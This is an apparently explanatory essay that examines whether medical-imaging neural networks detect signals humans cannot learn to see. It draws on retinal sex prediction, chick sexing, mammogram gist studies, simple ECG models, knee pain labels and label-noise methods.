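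The reply also needs separate evidence for each quantity. To support it, the testosterone network in Qatar would have had to rank men by their hormone levels, or women by theirs, and it could do neither.

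## Whether doctors cannot see the signs or were never taught them

When a network reads something from a medical image that doctors do not, doctors may still be able to learn to read it. Ophthalmologists fail to tell a patient's sex from an image of the retina, and Ilanchezian (2021) infers that the differences are "not obvious or salient". That is fair, but a sign that is not obvious can still be visible to someone who knows about it. Claim C, that the model extracts what people cannot extract even after training, depends on whether doctors fail because they cannot see the signs or because they were never taught them.

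### Four explanations for the same failure

The signal may be too faint for the eye. A digital photograph usually records each colour in 256 steps, and people can rarely see a difference of one step. If a patch of the retina were one step brighter in women than in men, a program could detect the difference by averaging thousands of pixels, but the patches would look identical to a doctor. Teaching would not help the doctor see the difference, although raising the contrast on the screen might.

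Doctors may be able to see the sign but not look for it, either because nobody has noticed it or because it is not yet in the textbooks. A few minutes of instruction might be enough to teach them to recognize it.

The evidence may be spread across many weak cues, each visible but barely able to separate men from women, so that a reliable answer requires weighing dozens of them together. Computers do this easily. People can do something similar with faces, since most of us can tell a man's face from a woman's without being able to list the differences, but we have had a lifetime of practice.

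Doctors may also lack feedback. An ophthalmologist usually knows the sex of the patient she is examining, so she has no reason to guess it from the eye and then check whether she was right. Without that kind of practice, she may not learn to tell sex from the eye even after years of examining patients whose sex she knows.

Of these explanations, only a faint signal is a limit of perception. Doctors can be taught the name of a sign and can practice with feedback, so the lack of either does not support claim C. Scattered cues support it only if people still cannot combine them after long practice with feedback. Several of these explanations can be true at once, each accounting for part of the failure.

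### Teaching ophthalmologists to recognise a patient's sex

Delavari and colleagues at the University of British Columbia used a network to look for signs that nobody had named, then taught those signs to doctors. They first trained the network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes to predict sex. Heat maps suggested that it relied mainly on the optic disc and the blood vessels. The researchers also used a program that alters a photograph step by step to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". Photographs altered towards "male" gained thick tubes that looked like vessels, and the disc stood out more sharply from its background.

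The researchers used these pictures only as a source of ideas. They wrote down 14 guesses, for example that men have larger discs or a darker ring around the disc, and then measured each feature in photographs not used to train the network. Nine of the 14 differences appeared in a first set of 100 photographs, and five of those nine appeared again in a second set of 400.

The table gives each difference in standard deviations, the usual spread between people of the same sex. The last row is one of the four that failed the second test.

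| Men's eyes compared with women's | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| More nodes (points where vessels fork or end) | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessel cover in the upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 |

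The differences were much smaller in the second set. That often happens when researchers pick the largest results from a small sample, because luck helped make them large. The differences in vessel length and vessel cover only just passed the second test. So the five signs are probably real but all weak.

The researchers then gave their paired test to the 26 ophthalmologists and to 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Everyone did 100 pairs with no time limit and no feedback, then had about 15 minutes of training, which included a short presentation on the signs and 50 practice pairs with the right answer shown on screen. They then did another 100 pairs without feedback.

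The training raised the ophthalmologists' score from 51.6% to 65.9% and the laypeople's from 52.0% to 66.2%. Years of examining retinas gave the doctors no advantage before or after the training. Both groups scored higher on the practice pairs, with 74% for the doctors and 80% for the laypeople, so either those pairs were easier or part of the skill depended on continuing feedback.

Fifteen minutes of training raised the score by 14 points, so at least part of the doctors' earlier failure was not a limit of perception. The experiment does not show whether the named signs or the feedback caused the improvement, because no group practised without the presentation. It also does not show how much more people would improve with a longer course.

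### Comparing people with networks

The doctors' scores and the networks' scores are on the same scale. A network's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen man's eye a higher score for maleness than a randomly chosen woman's. A doctor choosing between a man's eye and a woman's makes the same comparison, using her impression of maleness instead of a network's score. If she does not favour the left or the right picture, her percentage of correct choices is her AUC.

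The trained ophthalmologists had an AUC of 0.66. The network that suggested the signs to the researchers had an AUC of 0.66 on photographs from a public collection and 0.73 on photographs from Vancouver. Delavari and colleagues say that this is consistent with people having learned all the cues the network used. Equal scores do not show that people and the network used the same cues. The doctors did nearly as well as this network but much worse than the Google network, which had an AUC of 0.97.

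Differences in AUC are hard to interpret near the top of the scale, and researchers who study perception often convert them to d-prime (d′). This is the distance between the average impression that a man's eye gives and the average impression that a woman's eye gives, measured in standard deviations of the impressions. If both kinds of impression follow a bell curve with the same spread, then

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

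where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x. The √2 is there because a choice between two eyes compares two noisy impressions, and the difference between them varies more than either does alone. For an AUC of 0.659, Φ gives 0.41, and 0.41 × √2 is 0.58.

| Reader of the photographs | AUC | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before training | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Ophthalmologists after training | 0.66 | 0.58 |
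| Laypeople after training | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Vancouver researchers' network, public photographs | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| The same network, Vancouver photographs | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Google's network | 0.97 | 2.66 |

When independent cues are combined, the squares of their d′ values add, so two cues with a d′ of 0.3 each give a combined d′ of √(0.09 + 0.09), or about 0.42. Researchers therefore compare two readers by squaring the ratio of their d′ values, a measure called efficiency. The trained doctors' efficiency relative to the Google network was (0.58/2.66)², or about 5%, so they did about as well as the network would if it could use only a twentieth of its evidence.

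The 5% is only illustrative, because the doctors and the Google network judged different photographs, and the doctors' photographs showed only healthy eyes. The same calculation with the Vancouver network gives 46% or 100%, depending on the photographs used.

The squares are more useful for estimating what the lesson could have achieved. If the five signs were independent, someone who measured them all perfectly and combined them in the best way would have a d′ of 0.55 and choose correctly in 65% of pairs. The true figure is probably lower, because nodes, branches and total length largely measure the same thing. The doctors scored 66% by eye, so they must have used nearly everything in the five signs or picked up others from the 50 practice pairs. Either way, the lesson seems to have limited them more than their eyesight did.

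### Features that people can measure

The Google network must be using much more than those five signs. A reader would need almost 80 independent cues, each as strong as the number of nodes, to reach an AUC of 0.97. The Japanese formula shows how such a combination might work, using features that ophthalmologists already knew how to measure by hand.

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, measured the right eyes of 76 men and 36 women, with an average age of 26. Their measurements included the angles at which the main vessels leave the optic disc, the shape of the disc, and the amounts of red, green and blue at eight places around it. Men's retinas were redder. The researchers attributed this to the choroid, a layer of vessels behind the retina, being thinner in men, so that its large vessels show through. Women had more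 oval discs and an upper artery that ran closer to the macula.

The formula combined seven of these measurements. The researchers got its AUC of 0.78 by fitting it to 111 of the 112 people, scoring the one left out, and repeating this for each person. They mislabel this AUC as an accuracy of 77.9%. An AUC of 0.78 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1, roughly twice that of the trained ophthalmologists.

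Much of the accuracy seems to have come from colour. The amount of blue on the temple side of the disc averaged 40 in men and 52 in women, on a scale from 0 to 255. That difference alone would give an AUC of about 0.75. A doctor may well see that one picture is bluer than another, but she would have trouble judging from a single picture whether its blue is nearer 40 or 52. Cameras and lighting also change a photograph's colour, and this study used a single model of camera.

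Some of these differences appear as children grow up. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2023) photographed 109 schoolchildren every year from the age of about eight and took 54 measurements from each photograph. The AUC for judging sex from these measurements was close to chance at ages 8.5 (0.56) and 9.5 (0.46), then rose to 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5. The children and the camera stayed the same while the AUC rose at around the age when puberty begins, which is good evidence that the cue comes from the body rather than from how the pictures were taken.

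At 11.5 years, only five of the 54 measurements differed significantly between boys and girls, when chance alone would produce two or three. Boys and girls overlapped on all five, yet the combination of all 54 reached 0.73. Yamashita and colleagues conclude that many small differences, including ones too small to be significant, add up to a usable judgement. This supports the explanation from scattered cues. It does not support claim C, because people can find and measure the cues, and nobody in the study tried to combine them by eye.

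These results were slow to reach other doctors. A year after the first, Korot and colleagues wrote that clinicians were unaware of distinct differences between male and female retinas.

### Doubts about the Google result, and an online quiz

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) responded to the first Japanese study with a letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*. They pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the Google result, that Google had not shared its network, and that the network's heat maps gave little detail. Ophthalmologists had been guessing which cue the network used. Some guesses were anatomical, such as the distance between the disc and the fovea, and a less serious one was traces of mascara.

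Dieck and colleagues then trained their own network on UK Biobank photographs. It identified sex with 82.9% accuracy, which replicated the basic result. They also used it to test some of the guesses. In women, each cell uses only one of its two X chromosomes, which might produce a patchwork in the retina that men lack. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they can't have this patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 of them as female, so it does not depend on the patchwork.

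They looked for the cue by covering one small part of a photograph at a time with a grey square and recording how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of 120 photographs, and covering the centre of the macula did in about half. They then inspected hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores, and noticed that the angle between the main vessels leaving the disc tends to be wider in men. The Japanese group had measured a similar angle because earlier work had suggested that the shape of the eye differs between the sexes. Because the two groups arrived at this sign independently, it is more convincing than it would be on either group's evidence alone.

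Dieck and colleagues removed the colour differences by processing the photographs before training. Networks trained on the processed photographs also tended to disagree with those trained on unprocessed ones about particular patients. So a network can use colour if it is available and other cues otherwise, which again suggests that the evidence is spread over several features.

They also put a quiz online. It explained the vessel angle, gave 50 practice photographs with feedback, and then tested people on 50 more. About 210 people took it, including 30 ophthalmologists, although the letter also mentions 190 other participants, which would make 220. The average score was 54%, better than chance, and the ophthalmologists did no better than the rest. Pooling everyone's answers gave 58%.

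The best participants scored around 70%. Dieck and colleagues report that people improved with repeated attempts, which suggests that feedback may help. But top scores in a large group are weak evidence of skill. If 210 people all guessed at random, there would be an even chance that at least one of them got 35 or more of the 50 right (70%). In a group of that size averaging 54%, three or four people would do so by luck.

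The quiz showed one photograph at a time, which is harder than choosing between two. Its 54% corresponds to about 56% in a paired test, still well below the 66% in Vancouver. Participants in both studies had 50 rounds of practice with feedback, so the amount of practice does not explain the gap. The Vancouver lesson covered more signs, its photographs came only from healthy eyes, and its participants were probably more committed than people who found a quiz on the internet.

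Dieck and colleagues suggest that their network uses further features that are "unknown or even unconceivable to us". "Unknown" seems right, but to justify "unconceivable" they would need to show that people still fail after more training than 50 practice photographs and a tutorial about one angle.

### Day-old chicks

Delavari and colleagues compare their result with a much older one about chickens. Hatcheries that produce egg-laying hens want to remove male chicks as early as possible, but obvious differences such as the comb appear only after about a month. For centuries nobody could tell the sex of a day-old chick by looking at it. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, write that people in Japan discovered a visual sign in the late 1920s, the shape of a pinhead-sized bump inside the chick's vent. Professional sexers then learned to sort about 1,000 chicks an hour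 with over 98% accuracy.

Sexing chicks was reputed to take years of practice. Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years and asked him to circle the important spot on 18 pictures. They saw that the bump there is usually rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. They put this on an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read and gave it to people who knew nothing about chickens.

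These people classified 60.5% of the 18 pictures correctly before reading the sheet and 84% afterwards. A group that took the test twice without the sheet did not improve. Five professionals scored 72% on the same pictures. The professionals were at a disadvantage because the pictures showed mostly rare and difficult types, and because a sexer with a live chick can press on the bump to see its shape better. Still, after one minute the novices' mistakes had become much more like the professionals'. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

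The sex of a day-old chick was always visible, but before the 1920s poultry farmers could reasonably have said it wasn't, even though there was money to be made from finding the sign.

The professionals had instead learned by practising on live birds while experts checked their answers. One hatchery in the 1960s paid them a cent for each correctly sexed bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. When the sexers disagreed about a bird, someone cut it open to check. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide. Reliable feedback can evidently teach people a skill they cannot explain.

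Chick-sexing novices reached 84% after one minute of instruction, while the ophthalmologists reached only 66% after 15 minutes. The reason may be that, as Biederman and Shiffrar argue, people easily tell a bulge from a hollow but are slow and inaccurate at judging lengths and degrees of curvature. All five retinal signs in the Vancouver lesson are matters of degree, such as slightly longer vessels or a slightly darker ring. If Biederman and Shiffrar are right, part of the gap between people and networks may be a real weakness in human vision, though a doctor could get around it with a ruler or a measuring program.

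The other large difference is the amount of practice. Professional sexers took a little over three years on average to reach their best, at about a million birds a year. The Google network trained on almost 1.8 million photographs, while the ophthalmologists practised on 50 pairs. At five seconds a photograph, one person would need about 2,500 hours to get through the network's training set, more than a year of full-time work. Nobody has tried this with retinas. Until someone tries a course much longer than 15 minutes, the gap between 0.66 and 0.97 is weak evidence for claim C.

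### First impressions of mammograms

Studies of breast X-rays suggest that doctors can also take in information without knowing it. *Finding cancer in mammograms* describes an experiment by Evans and colleagues in which radiologists briefly saw pairs of mammograms, one of each breast. In some pairs, one breast contained a subtle abnormality. After a quarter of a second, the radiologists could tell normal from abnormal pairs with a d′ of about 0.7 (an AUC of about 0.69). After two seconds, d′ rose to about 1 (an AUC of about 0.76). Novices did no better than chance.

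In another part of the experiment, the radiologists saw the mammograms for half a second and then marked where the abnormality was on a blank outline of the breasts. Their marks were no more accurate than chance, although they could still tell that something was wrong. Evans and colleagues concluded that the impression comes from the overall look of the image and carries no information about location.

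In *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018) tested 23 radiologists on a set of images that included old mammograms reported as normal, from women who later turned out to have breast cancer. As their title states, radiologists can detect a trace of the cancer even when no specific sign of it is visible. The researchers needed the later diagnosis as a hard label to tell a correct hunch from a false alarm.

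The signal is weak, but in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021), radiologists again did better than chance and better than untrained observers. Giving them unlimited time instead of half a second made no consistent difference. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence* reports that the first impression contains information that a detailed inspection, by a person or a machine, does not capture. Its 19 radiologists judged 60 difficult cases, each of which one of two screening radiologists had originally got wrong.

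These experiments matter for claim C because they show that experts may have an ability they would not report. A radiologist who had reported one of the old mammograms as normal would probably have said that there was nothing to see. A test that makes people choose or give a rating, even when they feel they are guessing, can reveal such an ability. The untrained ophthalmologists scored at chance on a test of this kind, so it revealed no hidden ability in them. Radiologists spend years looking for cancer and sometimes learn from a biopsy whether they were right, but ophthalmologists have no comparable practice in judging sex.

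### A weak heart in five measurements

The best evidence on whether a signal was ever hidden comes from ECGs. Before the Mayo Clinic's network, cardiologists had no reliable way to detect a low ejection fraction (EF) from an ECG. Hughes, Somani and colleagues (2024), in *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction*, asked whether the task needs a deep network. They used 40,994 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from Stanford's hospital and counted an EF below 35% as low. They compared a Mayo-type network that worked from the raw trace with models that used only measurements the ECG software already makes, such as the heart rate and the heights and widths of the waves.

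The researchers trained all the models on the same patients and labels, then scored them on 11,518 patients they had kept aside. They also tested most of the models on patients from Columbia University's hospital in New York and on UK Biobank volunteers.

| Model | Stanford | Columbia | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network on the raw trace | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 555 measurements (decision trees) | 0.92 | | |
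| Five measurements (weighted sum) | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| One measurement | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

With 555 measurements, the simple model was almost as good as the network, and the difference was not statistically significant. Measured by d′, the weighted sum of five measurements is about 48% as efficient as the network at Stanford. It also did slightly better than a standard blood test for heart failure (0.79 against 0.77) among patients who had both.

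The best single measurement is the height of the T wave in aVR, one of the 12 leads. The T wave normally points down in this lead, and a shallow or upright one suggests a weak heart. Hughes and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians often ignore this lead, even though it is on the page in front of them.

The five-measurement model is simple enough to work out on a calculator. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 9.10. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) then turns that total, s, into a probability. The two patients in this table are invented.

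| Measurement | Weight | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the T wave in lead aVR (microvolts) | 0.00369 | −250 | 50 |
| Width of the main spike in lead V3 (milliseconds) | 0.0203 | 90 | 140 |
| Heart rate (beats a minute) | 0.0197 | 70 | 95 |
| Lowest point of the main spike in lead V3 (microvolts) | −0.000476 | −900 | −1,800 |
| QT interval, from the start of the spike to the end of the T wave, corrected for heart rate (milliseconds) | 0.00673 | 420 | 480 |
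| Sum after subtracting 9.10 | | −3.56 | −0.11 |
| Probability of a low EF | | 3% | 47% |

A cardiologist can see each of these features, and several had known links to heart failure. But she did not know which features matter or how much weight to give each, and researchers could work that out only from thousands of ECGs paired with echocardiograms. The claim that the signal was invisible does not hold up well for low EF, because much of it was visible but nobody had combined it. Pierre Elias, who makes claim C for EchoNext, is a co-author of this paper.

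A more recent study, *Web‐Based Application of Simplified Machine Learning for Detecting Reduced LVEF*, used only ten automatic ECG measurements plus the patient's age and sex. Its models performed about as well as earlier networks and also worked at two different hospitals. Because the models include age and sex, their results don't show how much can be detected from the ECG alone.

The simple models also held up better on new data in one case. On the UK Biobank volunteers, the network's AUC fell to 0.72 (the paper's text gives 0.74), while the five-measurement model stayed at 0.83. Hughes and colleagues suspect a difference in how the ECG machines process the signal, but they could not find it. Only 96 of the 34,280 volunteers had a low EF, so these figures are uncertain. At Columbia, the network still outperformed the simple models. The network does seem to extract information beyond the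 measurements, but some of it does not carry over reliably to new data.

None of this shows that a cardiologist could do the task by eye. Nobody in the Stanford study taught doctors the five measurements and then tested them, and a person who enters numbers into a formula isn't judging the ECG by eye. Doctors who read ECGs without the formula may still do much worse than the network, as the untrained cardiologists did in the EchoNext comparison.

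Low EF may also be an easy case for simple models. Some networks can detect from an ECG recorded during a normal heartbeat that the patient has atrial fibrillation at other times. Hughes and colleagues note that an earlier model built from simple measurements did far worse than a network at this task. Hidden atrial fibrillation is therefore a better candidate for claim C than low EF or identifying a patient's sex from a retinal image. But the standard measurements may leave out the feature that matters, as descriptions of chicks did before the 1920s.

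## Expert grades and patient outcomes as training labels

Hughes and colleagues could find the five ECG measurements that reveal a weak heart only because each recording in their data came with an echocardiogram. Most medical images come with an expert's reading instead, and developers often train networks to reproduce it. Some images, such as certain knee X-rays, have both an expert's grade and a label from another source, such as a test or the patient's outcome, so researchers can see what a network loses by learning from the grade.

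Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis, which damages the joint's cartilage and bone, on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale from 0 (no signs) to 4 (severe). They look for bony spurs, a narrowed gap between the bones, hardened bone under the cartilage and deformity. According to *VL-OrdinalFormer* (2026), readers' grades vary considerably, especially at grades 1 and 2, where the changes are slight and can look like normal anatomy. The grade is still the usual training label. Among the studies that *Deciphering knee osteoarthritis diagnostic features with explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) compares, 28 used it and only four used the patients' own reports.

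The grade predicts pain poorly, since many people with a low grade are in pain and many with a damaged joint feel little. Black Americans also report much more knee pain than white Americans, and the gap is almost as large among people with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress. Or the grade, which Kellgren and Lawrence developed in white British populations in the 1950s, may miss something inside the knee. Doctors would treat the two differently, because surgery can help only if the cause is in the knee.

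### Training on the patient's pain

*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* argues that a model trained on clinicians' judgements cannot outperform those clinicians. Its main counterexample is a 2021 study by Emma Pierson and colleagues, which used X-rays of 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Participants had X-rays up to five times over four years, and each time they answered questions about pain in each knee during activities such as straightening it fully. The answers give a score from 0 to 100, where lower means worse pain. Radiologists had graded the same X-rays.

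Pierson and colleagues trained a network on 2,877 of the patients to predict a knee's pain score from the X-ray alone, and tested it on the other 1,295. In the test group, Black patients' scores were 10.6 points worse than everyone else's on average. To find out how much of this gap came from the knee, the researchers fitted a formula:

pain score = a + b × group + c × severity

Here b is the gap that remains between groups whose knee problems are equally severe. The formula was fitted once with the radiologist's grade as the measure of severity and once with the network's prediction. The table gives b for each measure and, in brackets, the share of the original gap that the measure accounted for.

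| Gap in pain score | No adjustment | Adjusted for the radiologist's grade | Adjusted for the network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9%) | 6.1 (43%) |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 (16%) | 2.9 (32%) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8%) | 3.7 (30%) |

More than half of the racial gap in pain remained, so *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* overstates the result by saying that the network "eliminated" the disparities. Neither the network nor the grade predicts an individual's pain well, with R-squared values of 0.16 and 0.10. But when the researchers put both into one formula, the grade no longer added anything they could detect.

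They also trained the same kind of network to predict the grade, as a check on their method, and it reached an R-squared of 0.87. That high score does not make the grade a better label than pain. A network that copied the grade perfectly would explain pain only as well as the grade does, with an R-squared of 0.10, and would account for 9% of the racial gap in pain.

A network trained on radiologists' grades might do a little better than the grades themselves by averaging out the radiologists' errors. It would be unlikely to match the network trained on patients' pain, because the extra information that network uses does not seem to be in anything the radiologists recorded. The pain-trained network's predictions were just as strongly linked to pain after the researchers adjusted for the grade and 18 other features that radiologists score on these X-rays. Among patients who also had MRI scans,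 the radiologists' MRI scores accounted for 2% of the racial gap in pain, and the network's reading of the plain X-ray accounted for 52%.

During training, the network had to predict the expert labels (the grade and the 18 other features) as well as pain. Predicting these labels steered it towards medically meaningful parts of the image. The researchers chose the final version based only on its error in predicting pain.

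### Race and clinic as possible proxies

Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks can recognise race from an X-ray, so this network could have accounted for the racial gap by using race as a proxy, without detecting anything wrong with the knee.

Pierson and colleagues found that their network predicted pain better than the grade did among both Black patients and other patients, so it was not only recognising race. In a stronger test, they trained new networks without any Black patients, which therefore could not learn that signs of being Black go with more pain. These networks still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did, or roughly a fifth of the gap. Networks trained on equally many patients of all races accounted for 4.9 times as much as the grade.

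The fifth is good evidence of a cause that shows in the knee. The rest is harder to interpret. Pierson and colleagues think that a varied training set teaches the network about kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients, but it would also let the network use race as a proxy, and both may have happened.

The clinic is another possible proxy. Using X-rays from the same collection, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, networks predicted who avoids beer with 73% accuracy and who avoids refried beans with 63%, according to ZME Science. To test whether their network relied on recognising the clinic, Pierson and colleagues trained it on four of the five clinics and scored it on the fifth. On average, its R-squared fell to 0.13 and the share of the racial gap it accounted for fell to 31%, but it did better than the grade at every clinic.

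All five clinics belonged to one study, a weakness shared across the field. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* reviewed 33 studies up to June 2026 and found that 97% had trained on that study's data and only 27% had tested their networks on outside data.

### Whether reported pain is a hard label

Patients do not look at their X-rays to decide how much their knees hurt, so reported pain counts as a hard label, though it is much less exact than a birth date. *Machine Learning and ECG‐Derived Biomarkers for Objective Pain Assessment* points out that self-reports depend on how well a patient can communicate and that the person asking can influence them. Two patients may also score the same pain differently, one at 60 and the other at 75.

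Random differences in how patients report pain only make the network's task harder. But if one group of patients tended to report worse scores for the same sensation, a network that could recognise the group would learn to predict worse pain for its members. Its predictions would match their reports but overstate the problem in their knees. Patients may also report more pain after a doctor tells them that their X-ray looks bad, in which case the label would partly reflect the expert's reading.

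Among patients with equal pain at the start, each standard deviation increase in the pain the network predicted was associated with 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. This doesn't settle whether people use the pain scale differently, but it does show that the network was not just fitting how patients felt on one day.

Pain is also a useful label because it is what the patient wants treated. Knee surgery is easy to verify, but it can be a less direct measure of the patient's problem because it also depends on access to care. In the Osteoarthritis Initiative, Black patients and people on low incomes were less likely to have had knee surgery. The 2026 review found that networks predicting who would have surgery had a higher median AUC (0.87) than those predicting structural damage (0.78) or worse symptoms (0.79). But a network trained on operations would learn to predict who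 gets them, which partly depends on doctors' decisions.

The choice of label could affect who is offered surgery. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that considers patients for a knee replacement if they have severe pain and severe arthritis. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% with the radiologist's grade as the measure of arthritis to 22% with the network's prediction. It is unknown whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery, and the researchers call this part of their work speculative.

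### Mammograms labelled with later cancers

A later cancer diagnosis is a more reliable label than pain. Breast screening programmes keep mammograms that radiologists judged clear, and cancer registries record which of the women later developed the disease. Developers train networks on these old images to estimate each woman's risk over the next few years. Mirai, one such network, was trained on about 211,000 examples, 5,379 of them followed by cancer, and reached an AUC of 0.79, according to *Deep learning in breast cancer risk prediction*.

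Rothwell, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, tested Mirai and three commercial or company-built models on 112,621 British mammograms that radiologists had read as negative. Over the next five years, 1,225 of the women were diagnosed with breast cancer. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.72. A network that perfectly reproduced the radiologists' readings would have scored 0.5 on these images, because every reading was negative.

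Radiologists also grade breast density, the proportion of glandular tissue to fat, which is a known risk factor for breast cancer. *AI Tops Density in Predicting Breast Cancer Risk* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports a study of about 245,000 mammograms that compared density with a network called Clairity Breast as predictors of cancer. Of the women the network placed in its high-risk group, 5.9% developed cancer within five years, against 1.3% in its average-risk group. The rates were 3.2% for women with dense breasts and 2.7% for women with non-dense breasts.

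That comparison favours the network because it compares the highest of three groups with the lowest and omits the middle one, while the density figures cover everyone. A study in progress at six American and European centres avoids this problem by comparing groups of equal size. Libertad Digital's *La inteligencia artificial calcula el riesgo de cáncer de mama* (2026) reports its preliminary results for Transpara, another commercial network. The 10% of women with the highest network scores had about 30% of the cancers over the next five years. The 10% with the densest breasts had 13%, barely more than a random tenth would. The five-year AUC was 0.69, lower than the 0.73 to 0.75 in an earlier outside test.

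The networks also seem to provide information beyond the patient's history, as claim D requires. In a study by Arasu and colleagues, described in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a clinical risk model had an AUC of 0.61, five networks had 0.63 to 0.67, and combinations of the two had 0.66 to 0.68. Researchers at New York University compared a network that reads several years of 3D mammograms with Tyrer-Cuzick, a calculator that uses age, family history, genes and density. The network scored 67% and the calculator 56%, according to ICT&health's *AI voorspelt borstkankerrisico met eerdere 3D-scans*. The 432 women were matched on age, so the network could not have gained an advantage by estimating age. These gains over the patient's history are larger than those the retinal networks made for heart disease.

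Some of the skill probably comes from seeing tumours that already exist. HospiMedica's *AI Tool Predicts Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk from Mammograms* describes a study that scored each of the women's earlier mammograms. Five to six years before diagnosis, the median risk score among those who developed cancer was 2.1. It rose to 6.6 by the last examination, with the fastest rise in the final two years. Among women who remained free of cancer, it stayed at about 2. Similarly, Rothwell and colleagues' best network had an AUC of 0.77 for cancers that appeared before the next screening and 0.69 for later ones. Finding a tumour that radiologists overlooked would be useful, but it is a different ability from predicting a future one.

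Constance Lehman, the senior researcher on the Clairity study, says the network detects changes "that the human eye can't see". Nobody in the study trained radiologists to predict later cancer, so the study doesn't test claim C. The first-impression experiments count against her wording, because radiologists in them did better than chance on old mammograms from women who later had cancer.

The cancer label still depends partly on experts. A pathologist confirms a cancer from a tissue sample, so the diagnosis doesn't rest on a reading of the mammogram. But half of the cancers in the British study were found at the next screening, where a radiologist first had to notice something. A tumour that radiologists missed at both screenings would count as a healthy case until it caused symptoms or showed up at a later screening.

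Better prediction also may not improve health. Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster* (2026) reports on a review led by UCLA researchers, who say that evidence from routine screening is still missing and that it is unclear what doctors should do when a normal-looking mammogram gets a high score.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

A network trained on expert labels can be more accurate than the experts. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, demonstrated this with handwritten digits, where the right answers are known. Their small network misread 1.01% of new digits after training on correct labels, 2.29% when they replaced half of the training labels with random wrong digits, and 8.23% when they replaced 80%.

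This is possible because the wrong labels are random. When 80% of labels are wrong, about 20% of the images of a 3 are still labelled "3", and each of the other nine digits appears on about 9%. The network cannot memorise every label, so it learns the most common label for images that look alike, which is still "3".

The same happens when several readers vote. Suppose three readers each get 20% of images wrong, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err (3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 9.6%) or if all three do (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%), so the vote is wrong on 10.4% of images. Adding more readers lowers the error rate further.

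Now suppose the readers are just as accurate, but half of each reader's mistakes are on the same images, because the disease there takes a form nobody has taught them. These images make up 10% of all the images.

| Number of readers | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.0% |

Adding more readers never brings the last column below 10%, and a network that learns from the readers' labels faces the same limit. With enough examples, it learns how often readers would say "yes" to each kind of image. If it then gives the more common answer, it agrees with most readers even where they are wrong. It can therefore beat every individual reader, but not the majority vote of a very large panel.

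A network can get past this limit if it learns the true pattern but not the readers' shared mistakes, perhaps because the mistakes are harder to learn. Researchers have tested for this effect by having a weak language model label data for a stronger one.

Knee grades contain both kinds of error. When radiologists waver between grades 1 and 2, their errors average out. But they all use a scale that leaves out whatever the pain-trained network found, so averaging more of their grades would not recover it.

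### Modelling each doctor separately

Guan and colleagues used 126,522 fundus photographs that 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale, with most doctors grading only a small fraction. Two doctors grading the same photograph agreed 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded a photograph twice gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time. Since doctors often disagreed with their own earlier grades, much of their error was probably random.

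The usual method is to average the doctors' grades for each photograph and train one network on the averages. Guan and colleagues instead gave their network 31 outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs and one for all the others together. Each output learned to predict the grade its doctor or group would give, and the network averaged the 31 predictions for each new photograph. The researchers then learned a weight for each output, so that more reliable doctors counted for more. Doctors whose errors differed from the others' also tended to get more weight, because such errors are easier to cancel out.

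Three retina specialists graded the 3,547 test photographs and discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

| Training method | Share of photographs given the wrong grade |
|---|---|
| Average of the doctors' grades | 23.83% |
| Each doctor modelled, equal weights | 21.86% |
| Each doctor modelled, learned weights | 20.58% |

The best method removed about one error in seven, using the same labels. It did better than an older technique that estimates each doctor's reliability and corrects the labels before training. That technique lowered the error by only 0.09 points.

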